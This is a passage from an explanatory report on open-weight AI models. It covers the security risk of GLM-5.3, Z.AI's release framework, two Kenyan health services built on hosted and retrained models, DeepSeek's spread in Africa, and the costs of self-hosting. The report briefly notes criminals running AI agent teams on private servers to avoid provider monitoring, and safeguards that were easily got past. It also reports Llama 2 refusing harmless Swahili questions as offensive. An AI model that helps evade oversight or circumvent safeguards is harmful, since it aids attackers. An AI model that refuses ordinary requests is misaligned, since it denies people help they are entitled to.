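Even before GLM-5.3 appeared, security researchers expected open models to help criminals. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported their concern that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking much cheaper. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the danger comes from privacy as much as from the model's skill. Criminals could run teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in, much as the 2025 espionage group did with Claude, but on their own servers, where no provider would be watching. Saxe bases this forecast on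 what the models can do and does not claim that criminals already work this way.

The public evidence that they do is thin. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. Japan's institute mentions a report of attackers who ran an open-weight model on cloud servers they had hijacked, which shows how a group without expensive chips could run a large model. 10a Labs found that hundreds of programs for fraud or malware use uncensored models. This shows that people are building such tools, but not how much damage the tools do.

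A lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 hasn't been misused than it would be for a hosted model, because Z.AI has no logs of private use. Victims see an attack's effects but usually can't tell which model wrote the code. An investigator might learn this only from a seized computer or a careless mistake by the attacker.

But Lambert's argument is somewhat persuasive. If GLM-5.3 had made many criminals much more effective, defenders would probably have noticed a sudden rise in serious attacks, even without knowing the cause. A month is too short to rule out such an effect, since criminal groups need time to adopt new tools. The model's size also limits its use for now. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, counted 410,074 downloads in one month, but automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, and the figure doesn't show how many people can run it.

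### Z.AI's own framework

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published their risk framework for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer should release the model in stages, or restrict it to vetted users or an API while it decides about the weights.
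- **Red:** the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, for example in hacking or biological weapons. The developer should suspend the release.

The developer chooses a zone by weighing what the model makes possible, who could use it, where they might run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework gives no formula for combining these judgements. It advises stricter thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, and calls a worst-case fine-tuning test "a necessary step" before publishing weights.

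Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging because security partners tested the model before other people could use it, and Z.AI released the weights last. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.AI, so this assessment is partly the company's opinion of its own release. Still, the release did follow the framework's advice on staging, three months before the framework came out.

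It is more doubtful that Z.AI ran a worst-case test. Its model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks but none for a version retrained to be as dangerous as possible, though the company may have tested one privately. OpenAI described its test of gpt-oss in enough detail for others to criticise it, and Thinking Machines at least reported its conclusions about Inkling. The work Z.AI's partners have published is about flaws in other companies' software, not about what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3.

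Much also depends on which models GLM-5.3 is compared with. The framework bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and recommends lighter measures when it is well behind. GLM-5.3 was level with the leaders on CyberGym and well behind them on ExploitBench, so a developer could argue for or against lighter measures. But the best closed models come with monitoring and bans, so for an attacker who wants to avoid these, the more relevant comparison is with the open models already available. GLM-5.3 was clearly ahead of those.

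Z.AI hasn't published which zone it would put GLM-5.3 in. Its warning and the two-week delay suggest the yellow zone, where full publication would be justified only if tests had shown that the remaining risk was acceptable. Stronger safeguards probably didn't make the risk acceptable, since Anthropic easily got past them a month later. Z.AI could also have argued that the model's ability wasn't dangerous enough to justify withholding it, or that the benefits to defenders outweighed the risk, but outsiders could have judged either argument only if Z.AI had published a worst-case test.

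## Two health services in Kenya: one on a hosted model, one on downloaded weights

GLM-5.3 may well help small security teams in cities like Nairobi, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers have better evidence from two Kenyan health services. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, sends clinicians' notes to a hosted OpenAI model and gets advice back. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit, downloaded Meta's Llama, trained it further in Swahili and uses it to answer text messages from pregnant women and new mothers.

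### How AI Consult warns clinicians

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They study for three years, spend another year as supervised interns, and then treat everything from coughs to heart disease, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda's clinics have more than 100 clinical officers and record over 1,000 visits a day.

Penda introduced its AI Consult tool in February 2024. At first a clinician had to click a button to get advice, and many didn't, or ignored advice that was correct. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

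1. The clinician types in one field of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on to the next.
2. The record software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. It adds Penda's instructions, which include a summary of treatment guidelines, details of the local setting and examples of each level of alert.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician has to acknowledge the warning before continuing.

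The clinician can then change the decision or leave it as it is.

Penda adapted the model to its clinics by rewriting the instructions, without fine-tuning. Early versions gave red alerts for so many small gaps in patients' histories that clinicians might have started ignoring the alerts. Penda relaxed the rule for histories but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. It also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do.

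The speed of the tool's replies mattered as much as their content. Replies slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and a warning is awkward to act on after the clinician has told the patient what happens next. Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The table covers the main part of the study, which began on 1 March.

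| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking the patient's history** | 32% | 11 |
| **Choosing tests** | 10% | 28 |
| **Diagnosis** | 16% | 18 |
| **Treatment** | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. By the panel's standards, clinicians who had the tool still gave flawed treatment to about half of their patients.

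The physicians judged only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40 per cent of the patients.

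The tool achieved little until Penda's managers promoted it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians in that group left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same share as in the other group, where the software recorded alerts but didn't show them. Penda then appointed enthusiasts at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The AI group's share fell to 20 per cent. Visits took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the other.

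OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and helped with the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. The physicians didn't know who had used the tool, so they could not easily have favoured it. But OpenAI sells the model and stood to gain from a good result, so a study with less company involvement was needed.

### A randomised trial of patients' health

Four days later, Agweyu and colleagues began the trial they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers across all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and the trial included 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

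The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not show that AI Consult made patients healthier.

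The trial did not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

The quality of the notes improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the AI group had 74 per cent higher odds of a better rating for diagnoses and 71 per cent higher odds for treatment plans. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, although clinicians in both groups prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about equally often.

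The comparison may have understated the tool's effect. Clinicians at all 16 clinics could use the first version in 2024, and about half had used the new one in the earlier study. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes that would set off a red alert, so some clinicians in the trial's comparison group had probably already learned from it. Penda also audits its clinicians' work regularly. A clinic with weaker supervision might have more to gain, or might not get its staff to use the tool at all.

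Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant. She says she would otherwise have missed it. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. A trial that follows patients for two weeks could miss much of the benefit of such an early diagnosis.

### Teaching Llama Swahili

Jacaranda's messaging service, PROMPTS, began by texting health advice and reminders to women, who sign up free at public health facilities. Many soon replied with questions, and a single agent answered up to 100 a day. The volume grew to more than 1,000 a day, and in 2019 Jacaranda added a simple AI program that sorted messages by urgency and sent pre-written replies, according to IDRC, a Canadian development agency that later helped pay for a more advanced system.

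In October 2023 Jacaranda Health built UlizaLlama ("AskLlama"). It said that ready-made language models usually work badly in languages with little training text and are not adapted to fields such as health. Its *Model Card for UlizaLlama* gives examples from Llama 2, the model UlizaLlama was built on. Asked in Swahili what causes headaches, Llama 2 refused to use "offensive language or slurs". When asked for a story about a rabbit, it mistook the request for an ethnic insult. Refusal training had made Llama 2 cautious, but its Swahili was too poor for it to recognize these requests as harmless.

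Jacaranda changed the model in three steps:

1. It built a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, with a vocabulary of 20,000 Swahili tokens. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to break Swahili words into many small pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.
2. It continued the model's pretraining on about 322 million tokens of Swahili text.
3. It fine-tuned the model on requests and answers in Swahili and English. To save computing, it trained a small set of additional weights and then merged them into the model.

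OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed only something like the third step, so Jacaranda needed the weights. A non-profit could afford to train on the Swahili text because there was so little of it, less than 0.1 per cent of the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their *Deep Ignorance* models from scratch.

The resulting model had 7 billion weights and wrote much better Swahili than Llama 2, but it was not reliable. In one example on the model card, UlizaLlama's list of the ten best places to visit in Kenya includes Mount Kilimanjaro and Olduvai, which are in Tanzania, and ends with "Coffee Coffee Coffee Farms". Jacaranda advises other organisations to test the model for safety before using it, which is sensible because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

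Jacaranda has since moved to Llama 3 and trained versions for Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu as well as Swahili. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), reports that Jacaranda trained the PROMPTS model on more than a million health questions and answers. Jacaranda publishes models on Hugging Face, so another charity could adapt them, though UlizaLlama's licence does not allow commercial use. In March 2026 Jacaranda and a partner launched PROMPTS in Hausa and English in Kano, Nigeria, where they aim to reach 25,000 mothers, according to eHealth Africa (2026).

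### What the evidence on PROMPTS covers

PROMPTS has reached about three million women in Kenya and receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. AWS reports that AI answers about 70 per cent of them, mostly routine questions such as those about diet and exercise, while nurses handle urgent ones. In one case, the system flagged a message from a woman with a previous stillbirth who had a severe headache and blurred vision. Staff urged her to go to hospital, and she later gave birth to a healthy baby.

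The best study of the service is also a randomised trial, but it predates UlizaLlama. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, followed 6,139 pregnant women from 40 health facilities between November 2021 and August 2022. They randomly chose the facilities where women would be invited to join PROMPTS. At that time the service used the older AI program to classify questions and sent automated guidance in about 86 per cent of cases.

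Women invited to join did slightly better on five of the six groups of outcomes, including knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care and care of the newborn. They answered 71 per cent of questions about danger signs in pregnancy correctly, compared with 67 per cent in the other group, and 22 per cent arrived late at the facility to give birth, compared with 25 per cent. The researchers found no significant effect on whether women sought care when they had a danger sign, which is probably the outcome most closely tied to preventing deaths. The women reported all these outcomes themselves, and the trial was too small to measure effects on health.

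AWS also reports a 20 per cent increase in clinic visits during pregnancy, based on Jacaranda's own figures. This is much weaker evidence than the trial, because AWS sells computing services to Jacaranda and describes no comparison group. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the language model from that of the reminders.

The hosted service has the stronger evidence so far, because researchers tested AI Consult itself in a controlled trial but tested PROMPTS only before it had a language model. This does not show that hosted models work better in health care than downloaded ones. The two services also do different jobs, so even two equally good trials would not show which kind of model works better. A fair test would have to run both kinds in the same service.

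### Swahili in newer models

Jacaranda had a good reason to retrain a model in 2023, but the best general models have since become much better at Swahili. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models on what a teacher of young children needs to know about the language, such as its spelling and grammar.

| Model | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
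| **Leading models** | above 90% | above 90% |
| **Qwen3.7 Flash, the best of the cheapest hosted models** | 96.4% | 69.6% |
| **Qwen3.5 9B, small enough for a tablet** | 91.7% | 51.9% |
| **Gemma-4 E2B, small enough for a phone** | 73.0% | 40.7% |
| **Average of all models that fit on a phone or tablet** | 47% | 24% |

A new service could now probably get good Swahili from a leading hosted model without retraining. Small models, which a charity could most easily run itself, still do much worse in Swahili than in English, so retraining them may be worthwhile. The researchers asked all the test questions in English, so models may do worse in a real Swahili conversation. The test also did not cover medical advice.

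Language caused fewer problems at Penda, where the notes are largely in English, but local usage still caused some. The first version of AI Consult once misread "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

### Cost, staff and connections

GPT-4o cost an average of $0.04 per patient in Penda's trial. For the 400,000 visits Penda handles a year, that would be about $16,000. The saving on antibiotics per patient was nearly four times the cost of the model. But Penda also paid for the record software, the engineers, and the managers who persuaded clinicians to use the tool, none of which is included in the $0.04.

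Cost estimates for PROMPTS cover the whole service, including its messages and nurses, so they are not comparable with Penda's figure. The Rockefeller Foundation puts the cost at $0.74 per mother. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* puts it at about $2.50, with a target of $1.50 in 2026, and adds that Kenyan counties pay 10 per cent. Both foundations support Jacaranda. The two estimates may include different things, and neither separates out the cost of running the model.

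Retraining a model took more outside help. Jacaranda received a $1.4 million grant from Google's charitable arm for its generative AI work, The Standard reported in *Jacaranda to roll out AI-driven initiatives to improve healthcare systems*. Six Google staff also worked with its teams from April to October 2024, according to Techweez (2024). Penda needed engineers too, but they worked with the company that supplied its record software and never had to train or run a model. A small clinic without a technical team would find Penda's approach easier to copy.

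AI Consult needs a working internet connection during the visit, while women using PROMPTS need only a basic phone. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, a study of an earlier version of PROMPTS, noted that more than half of the service's users had phones without internet access. This advantage comes from text messaging, not open weights, since a hosted model could also answer text messages. Jacaranda's own system still needs a cloud connection.

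### Patient data and foreign companies

Penda sends clinical notes to an American company, so patients' information probably leaves Kenya. The software removes names, contact details and national identity numbers before sending the notes. Clinicians sometimes type identifying details into their notes by mistake, but Penda's data team found possible cases in only about 5 of every 10,000 notes in the 2025 study. A detailed medical history can occasionally identify someone even without a name, especially if the condition is rare.

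Open weights would let Jacaranda keep everything on its own machines in Kenya, but it rents servers from AWS, which is also American. Meta receives none of the women's questions, but Jacaranda has to trust AWS to store them securely. According to AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI*, one of Jacaranda's principles is to collect as little personal information as possible, which protects women wherever the servers are.

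The services also depend on foreign companies in different ways. If Penda still uses GPT-4o, it will have to switch when OpenAI shuts the model down in January. Because Penda never fine-tuned the model, it can send the same instructions to another one. A newer model will probably give better advice, but it may trigger alerts at different points, so Penda would need to test it again. After the shutdown, nobody can repeat the trial exactly. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the organisation probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without the tool, so a sudden loss of access like the Fable shutdown in June 2026 would be a problem.

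Meta cannot take back Jacaranda's copy of Llama, and Jacaranda could move it to another cloud company if AWS raised its prices. But Jacaranda still relies on foreign donors to pay for improvements and on foreign developers to publish better models it can build on.

### Who notices a wrong answer

At Penda, a trained clinician sees the advice before it can affect a patient, but this safeguard works only some of the time. Penda's own audit of 100 early cases found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review of the first version, in which physicians checked 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They judged that 115 responses (7.8 per cent) contained potentially harmful advice, most often about medication. Clinicians followed this advice fully or partly in 67 cases, though follow-up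 found that it had harmed no patients. In 118 other cases, the tool helped to remove a risk that was already in the clinician's notes.

Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In the later trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent safe and appropriate and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. During the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool issued several red alerts, including one to give oxygen. The software was unreliable at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

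A pregnant woman at home is less able than a clinician to spot a mistake. It is unclear how many of the model's answers a person checks before they are sent. Jacaranda has said that staff review and edit the answers first, but AWS describes AI answering most questions so that staff can concentrate on urgent ones. *Demo*, a conference paper about the current Llama 3 model, describes a second program that automatically checks the quality of answers while the service is running.

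Sorting the messages correctly matters most, because it determines which women a nurse contacts. The Rockefeller Foundation reports an accuracy of 90 to 93 per cent. If that applies to all 12,000 questions on a busy day, the system misclassifies roughly 840 to 1,200 of them. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, such as sending a question about diet to a nurse. The dangerous mistake is treating an urgent message as routine, and the overall accuracy figure does not show how often that happens.

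The companies that made the models are unlikely to catch such errors. Meta cannot monitor PROMPTS. OpenAI can monitor Penda's requests, but it checks for misuse, not for a wrong dose of a child's medicine. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. Penda can at least review the tool's inputs and outputs itself, and its managers had access to more than 8,000 exchanges a day.

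## Who uses which models in lower-income countries: the spread of DeepSeek

Penda and Jacaranda built AI into services that patients and clinicians already used. Most other people who use AI in lower-income countries open a chatbot themselves. Microsoft estimates how many people do this in each country, and in January 2026 it reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had become unusually popular in parts of Africa. The figures mostly show the appeal of a free hosted app rather than the success of open weights, though DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights.

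### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. News reports of the same research give different figures for individual African countries. Republic World (2026) gives 11 to 14 per cent for countries including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, while the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* gives 18 per cent for Ethiopia and 17 per cent for Zimbabwe.

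Even the higher figures describe a large share of a small market. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang et al., 2025) explains Microsoft's method and estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI in each country. Multiplying that share by DeepSeek's market share gives an estimate of what share of them use DeepSeek. The result is only approximate, because the two figures cover different periods and some people use several chatbots.

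| | DeepSeek's market share, late 2025 | Working-age people using AI, to mid-2025 | Implied share using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 89% | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| **Belarus** | 56% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| **Cuba** | 49% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| **Iran** | 25% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| **Ethiopia** | 11–18% | 6.4% | 0.7–1.1% |

Roughly one working-age Ethiopian in 100 therefore used DeepSeek. The figure for AI use in Ethiopia is an average for eight East African countries, including Uganda, because Microsoft had too little data on each one.

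### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft starts with usage data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share it. The data show visits to a list of AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Misra and colleagues then adjust for how many people in each country have a computer and how much of its internet traffic comes from phones.

Suppose that 30 per cent of Windows users in a country visit an AI service and 20 per cent of working-age people have a computer. The estimate is then that 6 per cent of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry twice as much internet traffic as computers, the estimate for phones is 12 per cent. Subtracting 0.7 points for people who use both gives a total of about 17 per cent. Two-thirds of this comes from phone use, which Microsoft did not observe.

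Data from Windows computers could understate DeepSeek's use, because phones may have helped it spread. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando, notes that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Microsoft also has limited data from Russia, Iran and parts of China, where DeepSeek has some of its highest shares.

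Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells its own chatbot, Copilot, and access to OpenAI's models. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in 2025 that the United States must win the race to spread its AI abroad as well as the race to invent it (Munga, 2026, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*). Evidence of a Chinese lead in Africa supports that argument. These interests don't make Microsoft's estimates wrong, but nobody outside the company can check the underlying data.

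Other measures give very different results. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, put DeepSeek at 3.2 per cent of worldwide chatbot traffic in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives DeepSeek 3.5 per cent of visits to seven leading chatbots in October. Statcounter (2026) gives it only 0.02 per cent worldwide for March, and Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, used Statcounter data to put it at 0.01 per cent in Africa in February.

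Statcounter counts clicks from chatbots to other websites, so it misses someone who asks DeepSeek for help with homework and never follows a link. Worldwide, DeepSeek's share of visits was about 160 times its share of these clicks. Statcounter's African figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people there use DeepSeek, and its figures contradict Microsoft's less than they seem to.

### A free app and published weights

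Microsoft names DeepSeek's published weights and free chatbot as causes of its spread. The chatbot needs no subscription or credit card, which helps in countries where few people have cards that work abroad. Chinese companies, including Huawei, also promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecom companies. US services face restrictions in Cuba, Iran and some other countries, so people there have fewer alternatives.

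None of these advantages requires published weights. People who use the DeepSeek app send their questions to DeepSeek's servers, just as ChatGPT's users send theirs to OpenAI's. DeepSeek can see the questions, change the model or start charging. A company with a closed model could offer the same free service, and OpenAI already has a free version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT leads AI search with Gemini chasing*, from the marketing newsletter Stacked Marketer, reports that ChatGPT is growing fastest in Africa and Asia.

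Microsoft's method also misses most use of open weights, because a company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own server never visits DeepSeek's website. The data leave out the women who text Jacaranda's retrained Llama. Penda's clinicians use OpenAI's hosted model, but they aren't counted either, because their record software contacts OpenAI directly. The estimates therefore measure how many people use hosted chatbots, and are almost no help in estimating how many benefit from downloaded models.

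Published weights help ordinary users indirectly, through competition. Any company with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it. If the developer charges $2 per million tokens and it costs another host $0.60 to serve them, that host can charge $1 and still make a profit, and customers can switch to it with little work. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell a closed model, so a customer who dislikes the price has to switch to a different model and test everything again.

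People already use many open models this way. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, relays a New York Times analysis of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 models. According to the analysis, Chinese open models accounted for about half of OpenRouter's use in August 2026, up from less than a quarter a year earlier.

### What African developers choose

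Developers have more reason than ordinary users to care whether a model's weights are open, because they may want to retrain it. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google researcher in Uganda, built Sunflower, which gives farmers weather forecasts and advice in more than 30 Ugandan languages. He tested American and Chinese models and chose Alibaba's Qwen. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) reports that he found it better at Ugandan languages, cheaper and easier to customise.

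Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, leaves out what happened next. Munga reports that Sunflower's developer used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who can't read well. Munga concludes that African developers choose models for practical reasons, not out of loyalty to China. Open weights also allowed Sunflower's developer to switch between companies and still retrain the model each time, an advantage that doesn't depend on DeepSeek.

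The savings can be large, but some published figures are hard to judge. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, used about a million legal files to adapt a Chinese open model for JibuDocs, which makes paper legal records searchable. He said development and maintenance cost about $25,000 and estimated that Claude would have cost more than $1 million, or more than a dollar a file. If a hosted model charged $5 per million tokens, processing a 10,000-token file once would cost five cents, so his estimate must assume much longer files, higher prices or repeated use. A cheaper hosted model might also have worked.

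Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, added Z.AI's GLM models to the Western models it already used. It found that the Chinese models did about as well at high-volume tasks such as extracting data, and cost less.

Worldwide counts also suggest that Chinese open models are popular with developers. According to Munga, Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen, compared with 83,000 derived from Google's models. 张 reports that 19 of the site's 25 most-downloaded open models are Chinese. But these figures track where models were made, not where people use them, so they can't show how many developers in Kenya or Nigeria downloaded one. Compressed copies and automated downloads also inflate such counts.

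### Richer countries still use AI more

Microsoft's broader figures show that a free chatbot has not closed the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers the period up to March, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the second-quarter figures in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Share of working-age people using AI | Global North | Global South | Gap |
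|---|---|---|---|
| **First half of 2025** | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
| **Second half of 2025** | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| **First quarter of 2026** | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| **Second quarter of 2026** | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

The gap between North and South grew in percentage points, and Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, and the Northern rate stayed at about 1.8 times the Southern one. The South in these figures has about 80 per cent of the world's working-age people, so it must include China and other countries that are not lower-income. Many poorer countries are well below its average. iAfrica gives Microsoft's first-quarter estimates as 23.1 per cent for South Africa, 14.8 per cent for Egypt and 10.1 per cent for Nigeria.

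Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83, where 1 is a perfect match in rank) between a country's income per person and its use of AI. Differences in internet access seem to explain much of this. Across the 111 countries with enough data, 17 per cent of working-age people used AI, compared with 9 per cent in the 15 countries with the least internet access. Among people with internet access, the rate was slightly higher in those 15 countries (23 per cent) than in the others (20 per cent). Counting only people with internet access raises Zambia's rate from 12 to 34 per cent.

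This suggests that many people would use AI if they could get online. But people in poor countries who already have internet access are probably richer and better educated than those who don't, so those who get online later may start using AI more slowly.

Estimates of AI use can vary widely depending on who is counted. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) contrasts that figure with another report's 8.7 per cent. The 97.5 per cent is the share of surveyed online adults who said they had used at least one AI tool in the past month. Microsoft's mid-2025 estimates for Kenya were 7.8 per cent of working-age people and 21.7 per cent of those with internet access. Counting only people online therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest may come from who answered the survey and what they counted as an AI tool.

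Some measures of chatbot use leave out DeepSeek users and people in some lower-income countries. OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* calculates use by age from visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it does not count DeepSeek. It also excludes Senegal for lack of data.

### When running your own model pays

A small organisation that wants to use an open model can pay a host for each token or rent chips and run the model itself. The choice depends mainly on how much it uses the model. If R is the monthly rent and p is the host's price per million tokens, renting chips is cheaper when the organisation uses more than R ÷ p million tokens a month.

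GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. The computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for both. The table compares this with a model of 8 billion weights, which fits on one ordinary graphics card. Rents vary widely, so the table uses assumed rates of $3 an hour for each large chip and $0.40 an hour for the small card. The price per million output tokens is $1.10 for the large model, which is what DeepSeek charged for its similarly large v3 model in early 2025, and an assumed $0.10 for the small one.

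| | 753 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory for the weights** | 753 GB | 8 GB |
| **Rent for a month of continuous use** | $17,520 | $292 |
| **Host's price per million tokens** | $1.10 | $0.10 |
| **Monthly use at which renting costs the same** | 15.9 billion tokens | 2.9 billion tokens |
| **Average speed needed to reach that volume** | 6,060 tokens a second | 1,110 tokens a second |

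Few services in lower-income countries come near these volumes. PROMPTS receives up to 12,000 questions a day. If every answer were 500 tokens, it would need about 180 million tokens a month, which would cost about $200 from a host of the large model and $18 from a host of the small one. PROMPTS would have to grow almost 90-fold before renting the large server became cheaper than paying a host, and 16-fold before renting the small card did. Hosts also charge for the text customers send, which lowers these thresholds, but engineers' salaries raise them.

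Hosts are cheaper because they serve many people at once. A chip has to read a large part of the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use a single reading to produce tokens for dozens of users. A clinic that runs its own copy for one request at a time bears the full cost of each reading.

Even for someone who already owns the computer, running a model can cost more than paying a host. Suppose a machine that uses 300 watts produces 50 tokens a second for one user. A million tokens takes about five and a half hours and 1.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $0.33, more than three times the assumed price from a host.

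Open weights usually save a small organisation money by giving it a choice of cheap hosts. Running its own copy makes more sense if it has confidential records, if it has retrained the model and can't find anyone to host the altered version, or if its internet connection is poor, since a small model on a laptop can work offline.

### Electricity, connections and languages

Many people cannot use any of these options. Microsoft reports that 88.9 per cent of people in the Global South have electricity, 65.7 per cent use the internet and 48.2 per cent have basic digital skills. The figures for the Global North are 98.1, 90.1 and 70.1 per cent. Models with open weights still need electricity to run, and a server with eight large chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, which is difficult to supply where the power often fails.

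An organisation that rents chips in another country needs a reliable internet connection and a way to pay abroad, just as it would for a hosted model. Local data centres could help with both. 张 describes a data centre that Huawei built with a Chinese loan at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. It provides computing for the Kenyan government, and replaces some dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on Chinese ones. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's digital economy ministry, said African countries wanted to use both American and Chinese technology rather than choose between them.

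A downloaded copy of a model would keep working after a cut-off like Fable's in June 2026. But a country under sanctions may also have trouble buying the chips to run a large model. It would then have to use smaller models or find a host willing to serve it.

Small models are also much weaker in Swahili than leading models. Retraining can narrow such gaps for one language, as it did for Jacaranda, but it takes text, money and skilled staff.

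Better language support in hosted models can also bring in many users without customers having to retrain the models. Microsoft links a sharp rise in AI use in South Korea partly to improvements in ChatGPT's Korean. On a Korean university entrance test, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. South Korea is rich and Korean has plenty of text online, so developers may be slower to make similar progress in Luganda or Hausa.

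### Who bears the harms

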